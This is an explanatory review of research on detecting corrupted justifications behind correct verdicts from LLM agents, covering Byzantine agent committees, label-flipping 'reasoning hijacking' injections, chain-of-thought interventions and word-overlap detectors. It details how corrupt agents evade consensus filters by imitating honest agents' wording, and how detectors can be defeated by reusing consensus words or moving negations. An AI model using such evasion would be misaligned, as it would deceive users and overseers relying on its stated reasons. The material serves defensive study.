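# Detecting corrupted justifications behind correct answers in the output of LLM agents

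## Why a correct verdict does not vouch for its justification

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task with some independence, reading documents, calling tools and returning a result. Agents that check facts or recommend decisions often return a short answer and the reasons for it. People who test such agents mostly score the answer, because they can compare it with an answer key. The reasons are harder to score, and an attacker can corrupt them without changing the answer.

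In a made-up example, a fact-checking agent receives the claim that Arctic sea ice is growing, along with two numbered passages. Passage 1 reports that satellites recorded less ice at the end of summer in the 2010s than in the 1980s. Passage 2 reports that the remaining ice is thinner. The agent correctly answers "refute" and cites both passages. It then explains that the ice has shrunk every year since measurement began and that shipping caused the loss. Neither passage mentions shipping or gives yearly figures. Checking the answer against a key and confirming that the cited passages exist would reveal no problem, but anyone who copies the explanation into a briefing passes on two statements that the evidence does not support.

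The *verdict* is the agent's short final answer ("support", "refute" or "insufficient evidence"). The *justification*, which some papers call the rationale, is the text and citations the agent gives to support the verdict. An *evidence identifier* is the label of a passage, such as "passage 1", and doesn't show whether the passage supports what the agent says. A justification is *grounded* if the evidence it cites supports it. An *honest agent* follows its instructions and is not controlled by the attacker, though it can still make mistakes. *Verdict-preserving corruption* is a deliberate change to the justification that keeps the verdict an honest agent would give.

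Most of the direct evidence on this kind of corruption comes from one preprint, *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* by Xu and Ounis (2026), written with Lei Zhang and Xianbin Wang. Their agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and judged claims from Climate-FEVER, a public collection of climate claims with evidence attached. Each agent had to fill in five fields:

- the verdict
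- a confidence value
- a list of evidence identifiers
- the justification
- the text of the claim

A program then writes the fields in a fixed order, sorts the identifiers, rounds the confidence to two decimals and raises an error if a required field is missing. This consistent format also lets software count the values in the first field without reading the fourth.

### A committee with corrupt members

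Xu and Ounis place the agents in a committee of *n* members, and the attacker controls at most *f* of them. The model comes from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" participant may do anything, including lie and collude. Xu and Ounis require *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 because in a smaller committee the attacker could split the honest members into two groups that settle on conflicting results. Their experiments use ten agents, two of them corrupt.

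The corrupt agents may write any text and coordinate with each other, but they cannot forge another agent's signature or get different honest agents to accept different versions of a message. In a "static" round they write without seeing the honest submissions, while in a "rushing" round they read those submissions first, which makes them more dangerous.

The committee takes the verdict with the most votes and accepts it only if at least 2*f* + 1 agents back it, which here means five. At most two of any five backers can be corrupt, so at least three are honest. (Signatures from enough backers make up a quorum certificate, a record that outsiders can check.)

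Suppose the eight honest agents split six for "refute" and two for "insufficient evidence". If the two corrupt agents vote "insufficient evidence", they lose six to four. If they vote "refute", the tally is eight to two. The verdict is the same one the honest agents would have reached by themselves, but its lead has grown from four votes to six. Corrupt agents that vote with the honest majority always widen the margin, because they add votes to the leading verdict and none to its rivals. Any vote count therefore makes the round look more reliable with the attackers than without them.

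Accuracy measures cannot detect a corrupted justification either, because they depend only on the verdict. Xu and Ounis use two such measures, one comparing the accepted verdict with the dataset's reference label and the other comparing it with the verdict that most honest agents gave. The two references differ on 14 of their 50 main tasks, so the choice between them matters for other purposes, but not for detecting corrupted justifications.

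A pilot study generated 40 corrupted justifications for ten claims. Some stretched the scope of a conclusion and others substituted a different chain of reasoning. All 40 kept the honest agents' verdict, cited only identifiers that existed in the task, and entered the winning group in a comparison system that certifies verdicts alone. Ten claims is a tiny sample, but the admission of all 40 hardly depends on sample size, because a rule that admits agents by their verdict must admit every agent with the right verdict.

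The preprint mistakenly gives the rate of mismatch with the honest verdict as 1 for both systems tested. By the preprint's own definition, that would mean every accepted verdict was wrong. An attack that never changes the verdict should give a rate of 0, or at least leave the rate unchanged. The preprint's remark that the measure carries no information about this attack is correct either way.

The test in an earlier version of the same work largely missed the problem because its attack generator made every corrupt agent aim for a verdict other than the honest plurality's. None of the 100 corrupt submissions in rushing rounds kept the honest verdict, and 22 of 100 in static rounds did so by accident. Grouping by verdict therefore removed nearly all of the attackers before any check on the justifications could matter. Xu and Ounis have withdrawn the safety claim they had based on those results.

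Attacks that change the label are a different problem, even when they work through the reasoning. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) studies text that an attacker hides in the data a model reads. The text supplies a false rule, for example that only emails with active hyperlinks now count as spam, and the model applies it without being told to change the task or the label. The paper defines the attack as one that changes the final label from what the model would have given on clean input, and measures success as the share of originally correct answers that flip. For Qwen3-4B with no defence, that share was 92.7% for spam, 89.9% for toxic comments and 78.2% for negative reviews.

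These numbers are high, but an ordinary accuracy check detects the attack because each success is also an error on a labelled test set. The same check misses corruption that leaves the verdict unchanged.

### Corruption, carelessness and unfaithfulness

A correct verdict can come with a bad justification even without an attacker, because an honest agent may have reasoned badly. Xu and Ounis asked a larger model, gpt-4o, to score from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported each justification, without telling it which agents were corrupt. About 18% of the honest agents' justifications scored 7 or lower, including one that cited no evidence and scored 2.

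The corrupted justifications did worse as a group than the honest ones. The judge scored 32% of them at 4 or below, against 2% of the honest ones, and the median corrupted justification made two unsupported assertions, while the median honest one made one. The worst kept the verdict "refute" even though its text said that the evidence supported the claim. No human had checked the judge's scores, and it is unclear from the preprint whether the judge read 40 honest justifications or all 80. The scores therefore support ranking the honest justifications above the corrupted ones more strongly than they support the exact percentages.

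Because the two groups overlap, a reader cannot tell from a score of 7 whether an attacker or a hurried honest agent wrote the text. Checking the text can at best establish that a justification is poorly grounded, and assigning blame requires other evidence.

Unfaithfulness is a separate problem, in which the stated reason does not reflect how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful justification can still be sound. For example, a model could guess "refute" because the claim resembles others it has seen, then write a good argument grounded in the passages. A model can also faithfully describe the bad reasoning that led it to a right answer.

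Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, looked for unfaithfulness in a fact-checking model called LLaDA-8B. This masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so an observer can see when each part of the output becomes fixed. On 500 real-world claims with evidence supplied, LLaDA-8B settled its verdict within the first few steps, well before it had finished the justification, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

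Devasier then forced a wrong verdict and let the model write the text around it. In 44% of cases, the text contradicted the forced verdict and argued for the right answer. In the other 56%, the text supported the wrong verdict through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or failures that the judging model classified as "other" (6%).

The justification did influence the model's verdict when the model had to rely on it. When Devasier fed those faulty justifications back with the words that gave away the label masked, the model's verdicts were right only 57.3% of the time, against 97.1% with justifications written by human annotators. Making the model write most of its justification before it could settle on a verdict also cut its accuracy, from 86.2% to 71.9%. These results come from single runs of one model with very short outputs, and Devasier warns that they may not carry over to other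 designs. Most LLM agents use models with a different design, which write from left to right.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), records of step-by-step reasoning increasingly serve as audit logs of what agents did, and an audit is unsound if the record is unfaithful to the actual computation. The survey adds that an attacker could exploit this by steering an agent to a chosen conclusion while keeping its trace coherent. But for verdict-preserving corruption the relevant standard is grounding, meaning whether the cited evidence supports the stated reasons, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

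### What readers can tell from a justification

Auditors are not the only readers of LLM justifications. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points to medicine, law and scientific research as fields where people have begun to treat these justifications as evidence for a decision. Other agents read them too, for instance when one agent summarises what a committee concluded and why. All these readers need some ability to tell a good justification from a bad one.

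Zhu and colleagues measured a nearby ability, which they call error verifiability: whether a justification helps a rater judge if the answer is correct. A rater judges each answer once without the justification and once with it. The answers then fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was. For each group the researchers take the share of answers that raters judge correctly with the justification in view, and the final score is the plain average:

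$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}})$$

FP are wrong answers that the rater at first accepted, TN are wrong answers at first rejected, FN are right answers at first rejected, and TP are right answers at first accepted. The four groups have equal weight so that a rater can't score well by accepting everything when most answers are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which is chance level, while a perfect score is 1.

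The study covered seven models and five benchmarks, two in mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500) and three in factual knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA), with 200 questions from each. Three small commercial LLMs acted as raters. Results on three of the benchmarks look like this, with accuracy first and $v_{\text{bal}}$ second:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.779 / 0.804 | 0.465 / 0.764 | 0.624 / 0.629 |
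| Tulu3.1-8B | 0.882 / 0.788 | 0.488 / 0.782 | 0.628 / 0.648 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.754 / 0.760 | 0.329 / 0.765 | 0.563 / 0.654 |
| Qwen3 | 0.978 / 0.653 | 0.980 / 0.516 | 0.712 / 0.639 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.959 / 0.569 | 0.985 / 0.567 | 0.833 / 0.563 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 0.972 / 0.640 | 0.903 / 0.833 | 0.771 / 0.590 |
| Grok-4 | 0.927 / 0.627 | 0.787 / 0.765 | 0.716 / 0.539 |

More accurate models mostly have lower scores, and the drop occurs mainly on wrong answers. When raters had at first accepted a wrong answer on GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B's justification led them to reject it 60% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3's.

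Zhu and colleagues overstate the pattern when they say it holds consistently across all five benchmarks. Llama4-Maverick is 90% accurate on MATH500, yet it has the best score there of any model. A model with 98.5% accuracy gets about three of 200 questions wrong, and those few answers determine half of its score. Stronger models also tend to fail on harder questions, where any rater would struggle, so a low score does not necessarily mean that their writing is more persuasive. The paper also gives Tulu3.1-8B two different scores on GSM8K, 0.839 and 0.788, at the same accuracy, so small gaps between scores deserve little weight.

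The researchers followed two models through the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Their tables show the verifiability score rising by 0.03 to 0.13 at the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, for both models on all four benchmarks reported. After that stage, the score moves by less than 0.06 in either direction, while accuracy mostly keeps climbing. Their description of verifiability as stagnant throughout therefore also needs correcting, because it fits only the stages after supervised fine-tuning.

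Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is 4 judgements out of 152. That is too few to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. When LLM raters answered without reasoning first, a justification raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. A justification seems to help a reader who could not have checked the answer alone.

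None of this tests verdict-preserving corruption directly, and $v_{\text{bal}}$ could not detect it, because a corrupted justification that persuades a rater to accept a right answer counts as a success. The evidence that readers get little from the text by itself is still relevant. Rewriting justifications in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language gave no consistent improvement.

Two methods did work, and both used outside information. In mathematics, comparing a response with alternative responses to the same question and flagging the disagreements raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, this comparison gave no reliable gain, but the score rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim in the justification separately and marked the errors in the text.

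## How justifications are corrupted while the verdict stands

Xu and Ounis study two ways to corrupt a justification without changing the verdict. A *scope shift* cites real evidence but widens or narrows the conclusion by changing its time span, its quantity or the strength of a causal claim. A *reasoning substitution* replaces the reasoning with one that the cited evidence does not support.

The made-up sea-ice claim from the previous section can illustrate both. The verdict is "refute" in all three versions:

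- Honest justification: "There was less ice at the end of summer in the 2010s than in the 1980s (passage 1), and the ice that remains is thinner (passage 2)."
- After a scope shift: "There was less ice all year round in the 2010s than in the 1980s (passage 1), and the ice that remains is thinner (passage 2)."
- After a reasoning substitution: "Warm currents are melting the ice from below (passage 1), and thin ice cannot regrow in winter (passage 2), so the ice cannot be growing."

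The scope shift replaces a single phrase. The new sentence might be true, but passage 1 covers only one season, so it doesn't support that sentence. A shift can also narrow a conclusion. If the attacker wrote "in one or two summers of the 2010s", a difference between decades would look like a couple of bad years.

The reasoning substitution rewrites nearly all of the justification. The new argument relies on currents and winter regrowth, which neither passage mentions, yet it cites both passages and reaches the correct verdict. Most detectors catch a reasoning substitution more often than a scope shift because it changes more of the text.

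### Imitating the honest agents

Xu and Ounis ran each type of corruption at two levels of evasion. At the *naive* level, the model that writes the attack only has to corrupt the justification. At the *evasive* level, it also has to imitate the honest agents' vocabulary, sentence structure, length and usual range of confidence values. If the honest agents in the sea-ice round all write one plain sentence and give a confidence near 0.9, an evasive attacker does the same.

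The protocol has no answer key for justifications and can only compare the submissions with each other, so a corrupted justification that imitates the others is harder to detect.

The evasive level is still a fairly mild test because the attacking model is instructed in words and does not target a particular detector. Xu and Ounis did not test a more determined attacker, who could reuse the honest agents' exact words and change only how those words relate to each other, or keep rewriting a text until a known detector passed it.

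### An earlier test that never reached the justifications

The first version of the work used four other attacks: reversing the central claim, removing qualifications, inventing causal links, and making up details such as dates and institutions. Although most of these sound like attacks on the justification, the attackers also had to change the verdict. The protocol compares texts only within the largest verdict group, so it excluded most of the attackers before comparing any texts.

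The results of that test fit this explanation. In rushing rounds, where attackers read the honest submissions first, the protocol accepted no texts from corrupt agents. But the comparison system, which counts votes without comparing justifications, also kept corrupt agents out of its certified set. In static rounds, where attackers write without seeing the honest submissions, corrupt agents made up 6.9% of the protocol's accepted set on average, against 8.8% in the comparison system.

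The static attackers could not see the honest votes, so they sometimes matched the majority by accident. The rushing attackers never matched it this way, which made them easier to exclude even though they were supposed to be more dangerous.

The earlier test has two other flaws. The static rounds used 25 attacks of each type, but the rushing rounds used 29, 9, 41 and 21, so any difference in results could come from the mix of attacks as well as the timing. The honest agents were also unanimous on 40% of the 50 tasks, which left about 30 on which the competing methods could have reached different decisions.

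### The pilot with 40 attacks

Xu and Ounis needed attackers inside the winning group to test the comparison of texts, and their pilot provided them. The pilot used ten Climate-FEVER claims, of which four had the reference label "insufficient evidence", three "refute" and three "support". For each claim, gpt-4o-mini wrote four attacks, one for each combination of corruption type and evasion level. All 40 attacks had the honest verdict and real citations, and generating them cost $0.014.

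Xu and Ounis then ran the protocol's actual code on committees from their main experiment, placing these attacks in the two corrupt slots alongside the 80 justifications that honest agents had written for the same claims. The protocol turns each submission into a vector using a sentence encoder, which is a neural network, and measures the angles between the vectors. It links any two submissions in the winning group whose vectors are within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of each other. The largest linked set becomes the accepted core if it has at least five members.

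The table below shows how many attacks entered that core and how many lay within 37 degrees of the honest centre, a point that minimises the total distance to the honest agents' vectors. The researchers can calculate this centre because they know which agents are honest, but the protocol cannot.

| Corruption | Evasion level | Within 37° of the honest centre | In the accepted core |
|---|---|---|---|
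| Scope shift | Naive | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reasoning substitution | Naive | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Scope shift | Evasive | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reasoning substitution | Evasive | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Overall, 35 of the 40 attacks entered the core, with rates between 70% and 100% depending on the condition. The protocol accepted a result in all ten rounds at both evasion levels, and Xu and Ounis count all of those results as contaminated. This finding covers which texts entered the core, but the paper does not report how far the attacks moved the summary vector that the protocol computes from it.

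More attacks entered the core than lay near the honest centre because the protocol accepts chains of links. For example, a corrupted text 50 degrees from the main cluster of honest texts is too far away to link to it directly, but an honest text halfway between them is 25 degrees from each and connects the two.

In Xu and Ounis's counts, four naive scope shifts and one evasive one lay beyond 37 degrees, as did some reasoning substitutions. This suggests that a strict distance limit would exclude some of both, although Xu and Ounis say it would exclude no scope shifts. The exact number is uncertain because the protocol would have to measure from one of the submitted texts instead of the honest centre.

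A tighter limit runs into another problem. When no core of five forms, the protocol falls back on the vote count and accepts the whole winning group without comparing texts. As Xu and Ounis reduced the limit from 0.85 to 0.45 radians, the share of attacks admitted rose from 85% to 100%. At 0.45 radians no round formed a core at all, so the text comparison excluded nobody. (They also quote "85–100%" as the general admission rate, but that range comes from this test of different limits and not from the four conditions in the table.)

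Each row of the table is based on ten attacks. Xu and Ounis estimate the uncertainty at roughly 15 percentage points either way, which is about one standard error for a rate of 70%. A conventional 95% interval for 7 of 10 is much wider, from about 35% to 93%, and even 10 of 10 is compatible with a true rate of 70%. Evasion appeared to help the attackers, but for reasoning substitution the improvement was one extra attack in each column.

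These numbers show that the filter often admits corrupted justifications, but they are too small to rank the conditions reliably. Xu and Ounis later used the same four conditions to compare detectors on 50 claims with 200 attacks, but the admission counts and harm scores come from the original 40.

### How much harm the attacks did

A high admission rate would matter little if the attacks were harmless, since a text that only rewords an honest justification belongs in the core. Xu and Ounis therefore collected grounding scores from gpt-4o before looking at which attacks had entered the core. The model was given only the claim, the cited evidence, the verdict and the justification.

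| | Honest | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 8 or more | 82% | 20% |
| Score between 4 and 8 | 16% | 48% |
| Score of 4 or less | 2% | 32% |
| Average number of unsupported assertions | 0.93 | 2.20 |

Eight of the 40 corrupted texts still scored 8 or more, which Xu and Ounis describe as essentially clean. Some of these attacks may have failed, because the compliance check covered the verdict and the identifiers but not whether the text contained the requested error. Others may have contained errors too subtle for the judge to catch, such as a scope shift that changes only a phrase. Even if all eight were harmless and entered the core, 27 of the 35 admitted attacks still scored below 8.

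The judge rated reasoning substitutions as less well supported than scope shifts. On a scale where 10 means completely unsupported, the median score was between 4.5 and 5.5 for reasoning substitutions, 3 to 4 for scope shifts, and 2 for honest justifications.

This difference complicates Xu and Ounis's argument that, because weak attacks already get in, stronger ones can only get in more often. That makes sense if "stronger" means better disguised. But in the pilot, the more harmful type of corruption entered the core less often, and harm and admission had a correlation of −0.33 (95% interval −0.61 to 0.08). Because the interval includes zero, the data neither establish nor rule out a trade-off between doing damage and going unnoticed.

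Xu and Ounis did not calibrate the judge against human labels, so they say about 100 human-labelled justifications would be needed before its scores could be treated as measurements. They also use the same judge as one of the detectors they compare, so its mistakes affect both the measure of harm and the test of which detectors can identify it.

### Other ways that answers and reasons come apart

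Most attacks on a model's reasoning aim to change its answer. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by something in the input, and describes how attackers use false reasoning steps to steer the final output. A model's written reasoning can also fail while its answer stays the same, even when nobody has written a false justification. For example, a barely noticeable change to the question can make the reasoning inconsistent or nonsensical.

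Models can also reach the right answer after someone inserts a bad step into their chain of thought, the step-by-step working they write before answering. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests this in nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. All nine models had already solved every problem, so that later errors would come from the interference.

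The researchers cut each chain at five points, about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through, and discarded the rest. They then made one of seven changes:

- had another model write the next step
- paraphrased the whole chain up to that point
- filled the last step with random characters
- replaced the last step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph
- added an incorrect step
- inserted a false mathematical fact
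- replaced the last step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The original model then continued from the altered chain eight times. The main measure counts a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reach the correct answer. The study produced about 2.9 million continuations.

The models recovered in most cases, often almost perfectly. Larger models did better, and early changes did more damage than late ones. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions made the reasoning more than 200% longer in some settings.

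Paraphrasing the reasoning preserved its content, which the researchers confirmed by comparing 100 examples by hand, but it removed expressions of doubt, shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy. Rewording could therefore harm the answer, even though a false statement often did not.

Many of these models are also good at finding errors when asked. In a separate test, von Recum and colleagues had models locate the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. On multistep arithmetic problems, QwQ-32B succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4, an older model without this kind of reasoning training. But on logical deduction, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 31.4% and 25.0%, below GPT-4's 40.7%.

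The recovery rates may be somewhat too high, because the models faced only problems that they could already solve and some of the supposedly incorrect steps may have been correct. In the example that von Recum and colleagues print, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number produces a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly incorrect step says that the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true, and the answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. A correct step gives the model nothing to recover from, though one example can't show how common such steps were.

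A model that recovers from a false step may retract it later in the chain, so a reader of the whole text can see the correction. An attacker who corrupts a finished justification has no reason to add such a correction.

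## Deterministic checks on words, citations and values

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule and gives the same result for the same input on every machine. The checks in this section compare words, citation labels, quotations or numbers. They take little compute and anyone can repeat them, but they can detect a corrupted justification only if the corruption changes what they compare.

### Comparing an agent's words with the majority's

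Lexical conformity measures how far an agent's vocabulary overlaps with the words that most other agents used. Xu and Ounis calculate it for each agent in a committee as follows:

1. Convert every agent's text to lower case and split it at the spaces.
2. Collect the words that appear in more than half of the other agents' texts. These words form the consensus vocabulary.
3. Count the words that appear in both the agent's text and the consensus vocabulary.
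4. Count the distinct words that appear in either.
5. Divide the first count by the second and subtract the result from 1.

The ratio in the last step is the Jaccard overlap, a standard measure of how similar two sets are. If $W$ is the set of words in the agent's text and $C$ is the consensus vocabulary, the score is:

$$s = 1 - \frac{|W \cap C|}{|W \cup C|}$$

A score of 0 means that the agent used exactly the consensus words, and a score of 1 means that it used none of them. Higher scores are more suspicious.

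In a committee of ten, each agent has nine peers, and a word enters the consensus if at least five of them use it. Two corrupt agents can't add a word by themselves, but they can bring it up to five when three or four honest agents also use it.

Suppose the consensus vocabulary is {sea, level, rose, 20, cm, since, 1900}. The table shows how some made-up justifications would score.

| Justification | Shared words | Distinct words in either set | Score |
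|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level rose 20 cm since 1900 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Globally sea level rose 20 cm since 1900 | 7 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Sea level rose 20 cm everywhere every decade | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Tide gauges at many coastal stations show sea level rose 20 cm since 1900 | 7 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Sea level rose | 3 | 7 | 0.571 |

The second justification adds one harmless word and scores 1 − 7/8 = 0.125. The third is a scope shift that turns a rise over more than a century into a rise every decade. It drops two consensus words and adds three new ones, so it scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

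The last two rows are honest justifications, one wordy and one terse. The wordy one scores the same as the scope shift and the terse one scores higher, so any threshold that catches the scope shift would also flag both. The problem is realistic because Xu and Ounis gave their honest agents five prompt styles, including a concise one and one for a domain specialist.

Splitting at spaces is also crude. It treats "1900" and "1900." as different words because of the full stop, and it doesn't match "rose" with "risen". These mismatches add noise to the scores of honest agents that agree completely.

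The calculation doesn't need decimals. A committee can fix a minimum overlap as a fraction $p/q$ and accept an agent if

$$q \cdot |W \cap C| \ge p \cdot |W \cup C|$$

With a minimum of 3/4, the "globally" version passes because 4 × 7 = 28 is at least 3 × 8 = 24. The scope shift fails because 4 × 5 = 20 is less than 3 × 10 = 30. Both sides are whole numbers, so rounding differences between machines can't change the result.

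The word sets in Xu and Ounis's experiment contain single words, but those in their appendix on the whole-number version contain "shingles", which are short overlapping sequences. They don't give the length of a shingle, and the choice affects which corruptions the check can catch.

### What word overlap misses

Lexical conformity ignores word order. "Rainfall follows deforestation" and "deforestation follows rainfall" contain the same three words, so they always get the same score, even though they put the events in opposite orders. In the sea-level example, even the absurd "sea level rose 1900 cm since 20" would score 0.

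Negation has the same problem. An attacker can change "the loss is not seasonal and the ice is thinner" to "the loss is seasonal and the ice is not thinner" by moving only "not", so both sentences contain the same words.

Comparing two-word shingles would catch the rainfall example. The first sentence contains "rainfall follows" and "follows deforestation", while the second contains "deforestation follows" and "follows rainfall", so they share no shingles. But changing one word in the middle of a sentence removes two shingles, so an honest agent's ordinary rephrasing would also look more suspicious.

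Small edits are hard to detect even when they introduce new words. Suppose an agent's text matches a consensus of $k$ distinct words and the attacker replaces one of them with a new word. The two sets then share $k-1$ words out of $k+1$, so the score rises from 0 to $2/(k+1)$. This is 0.25 for seven words but only 0.033 for 60 words, which is less than the 0.125 for adding "globally" to the short example.

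In real prose, changing a word can alter the scope of a conclusion without changing its score. Most texts contain many words that the majority did not use. If "often" is one of these words, replacing it with "always" leaves both the number of shared words and the total the same, provided that "always" is also outside the consensus and new to the text.

Surprisingly, given these limits, lexical conformity separated corrupted from honest justifications better than the four alternatives Xu and Ounis tested: a comparison of citations, a sentence encoder, a classifier that checks each sentence against the evidence, and a language model that grades the support. They explain that sentence encoders learn to ignore differences in wording, whereas lexical conformity keeps every word, including the ones the attacker changed. This is probably only part of the explanation, because changing a few words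 in a long text barely affects the score. The attacking model may also have used different vocabulary throughout its justification. Xu and Ounis don't report how many words a typical attack changed, so their results don't show how much each effect contributed. A useful test would be to edit only the scope-setting words in honest justifications.

Xu and Ounis did not test the more serious threat, a determined attacker who reuses the honest agents' words but changes the relations between them. They accept that this attack would defeat the check by construction, and they call their ranking of the methods provisional until someone tests it. A rushing attacker could work out most of the consensus vocabulary from the honest submissions before sending its own.

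Xu and Ounis point out that an attacker who must reuse the honest agents' words can say fewer things. The restriction matters in a seven-word sentence, where most rearrangements are nonsense. It is weaker in a paragraph that contains "not", "more", "less", "before" and "after", because the attacker can use these words to reverse many statements while staying within the consensus vocabulary.

Errors that most agents share also pass the check. If seven of ten agents write that the ice has shrunk every year, those words become the consensus, and an agent that correctly says the evidence only compares two decades looks suspicious. Xu and Ounis acknowledge that the check could approve ten agents that all make the same unsupported claim. The risk may be higher in their setup because all the agents in a round ran on the same model, and copies of one model may tend to make similar mistakes.

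Xu and Ounis argue that a committee protocol only has to establish that its members said the same thing, which does not require understanding what they said. This is a fair defence for that purpose, although the rainfall example shows that agents can use the same words without making the same claim. The check also needs several agents to work on one task, because a single agent has no consensus to compare with. Running ten agents costs roughly ten times as much as running one.

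### Comparing the citations

The same calculation works on evidence identifiers instead of words. The program collects the identifiers that more than half of the other agents cited and calculates how far each agent's list differs from that set. This seems a natural check to add, because the citation lists already have a fixed format and identifiers can't be rephrased.

Suppose most agents cite passages 1 and 2. An attacker who cites both and misrepresents them scores 0, the least suspicious result possible. An honest agent who cites only passage 1, having found it sufficient, shares one identifier out of two and scores 0.5. The honest agent therefore ranks as more suspicious than the attacker.

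Xu and Ounis tested this method on 200 corrupted and 400 honest justifications. They measured it by AUROC, which is the probability that a check scores a random corrupted justification as more suspicious than a random honest one, with 0.5 being chance. The results ranged from 0.552 to 0.614 across the four combinations of corruption type and evasion level. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the honest justifications, the check caught none of the 200 corrupted ones. (Xu and Ounis write that two of the four AUROC values fall below chance, but their table puts all four slightly above it.)

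The result follows from the design of the attacks, which misread real passages instead of inventing new ones. Xu and Ounis still recommend including the citation list in the committee's signed record so that an auditor can find and read the passages.

An earlier version of Xu and Ounis's protocol relied much more on citations. It linked agents whose citation lists overlapped enough and removed agents with too few links, on the theory that an attacker who invented citations would be isolated. At the settings they chose, this filter did not change which rounds ended in a result. With looser settings, it mostly caused more rounds to end without one. They have since removed the filter from the main protocol.

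A program can also check whether each cited passage exists, without a committee. In an audit of their earlier attacks, Xu and Ounis found that 3 of the 100 submissions from corrupt agents in rushing rounds cited an identifier that did not belong to the task. Their original validation missed these, but the software now rejects them. This check catches invented identifiers with almost no risk of a false alarm, but an attacker can avoid it by copying an identifier from the task.

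### Looking for expected wording

The simplest check on a single agent's text looks for words or phrases that a good justification would contain. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how much such checks reveal. They asked seven open-weight LLMs whether transactions in a synthetic banking dataset were part of a money-laundering scheme. Each model received 12 worked examples and a text description of the accounts and transfers around a transaction.

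The researchers then used checks for lexical markers to audit 1,000 outputs, sampled by outcome from one run of each model. The checks passed 84.5% of the outputs with a correct verdict and 56.2% of those with an incorrect one.

A pass is therefore weak evidence that an output is correct. If half the outputs in a batch were correct, a pass would raise the probability of correctness from 50% to 60%. A failure would be more informative, lowering it to 26%. But a reviewer who rejected every failure would discard 15.5% of the correct outputs and still accept more than half of the incorrect ones.

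There is also reason to doubt that the correct verdicts came from good reasoning. The models labelled most transactions as illicit, and their precision (the share of flagged transactions that really were illicit) was close to what flagging everything would achieve. The prompts did not explicitly identify the transaction to be judged, and in 324 of the 3,753 test cases the description omitted it. A model can still produce the expected terms under these conditions, but it has little basis for applying them to the right transaction.

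The audit compares the checks with the verdicts, not with how well the evidence supports each explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about verdict-preserving corruption. An attacker who knew the list of markers could include them.

### Checking quotations and calculations

A quotation check finds the text between quotation marks in the justification, makes spacing and line breaks consistent, and searches for the same string in the cited passage. If the string is missing, the agent has invented the quotation, altered it or cited the wrong passage.

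This works well for invented quotations but doesn't check the words around a real one. In the earlier sea-ice example, passage 1 might read, "Satellites recorded less ice at the end of summer in the 2010s than in the 1980s." An attacker could write that satellites recorded "less ice" all year round. The quotation would pass because "less ice" appears in the passage, but the false part, "all year round", is outside the quotation marks.

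Requiring agents to quote whole sentences makes this trick easier for a human to spot, but the program still can't detect it. The phrase "at the end of summer" would appear next to the conclusion that contradicts it. Exact matching also produces false alarms when an honest agent corrects a spelling mistake or shortens a quotation with an ellipsis, unless the rule allows for these changes.

Calculations are easier to check because the program can repeat them. Suppose the passages give an ice area of 7.0 million square kilometres for the 1980s and 4.2 million for the 2010s, and the agent writes in its justification that the area fell by 40%. The program calculates (7.0 − 4.2)/7.0 = 0.40 and accepts the figure. If the agent had written 60%, perhaps because it calculated 4.2/7.0 without subtracting the result from 1, the program would flag it.

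For this to work, the agent has to list its inputs and formula in a fixed format. Otherwise, the program has to guess which numbers in a paragraph belong together. The program also needs trustworthy inputs, which can come from the evidence or from signed records of tool outputs.

Correct arithmetic does not prevent a scope shift. The attacker could keep the accurate figure of 40% but falsely write that the fall took ten years, or that shipping caused it. Recalculating would confirm the percentage in both cases. The check could catch the false time span if the format included the dates, but it could not test the causal claim, which involves no calculation.

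### Looking up values

A program can check a factual claim in a justification against a reference database that covers it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that does this for chemistry. It extracts pairs of names and values from a model's reasoning, such as a drug and its molecular formula, and checks them against known physical laws and three databases: PubChem, the Materials Project and CCCBDB. It starts with the suitable check that needs the least computation.

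A molecular formula has to match the database exactly. For a quantity, the program flags the stated value $v$ if it differs from the reference value by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$|v - v_{\text{ref}}| > \tau$$

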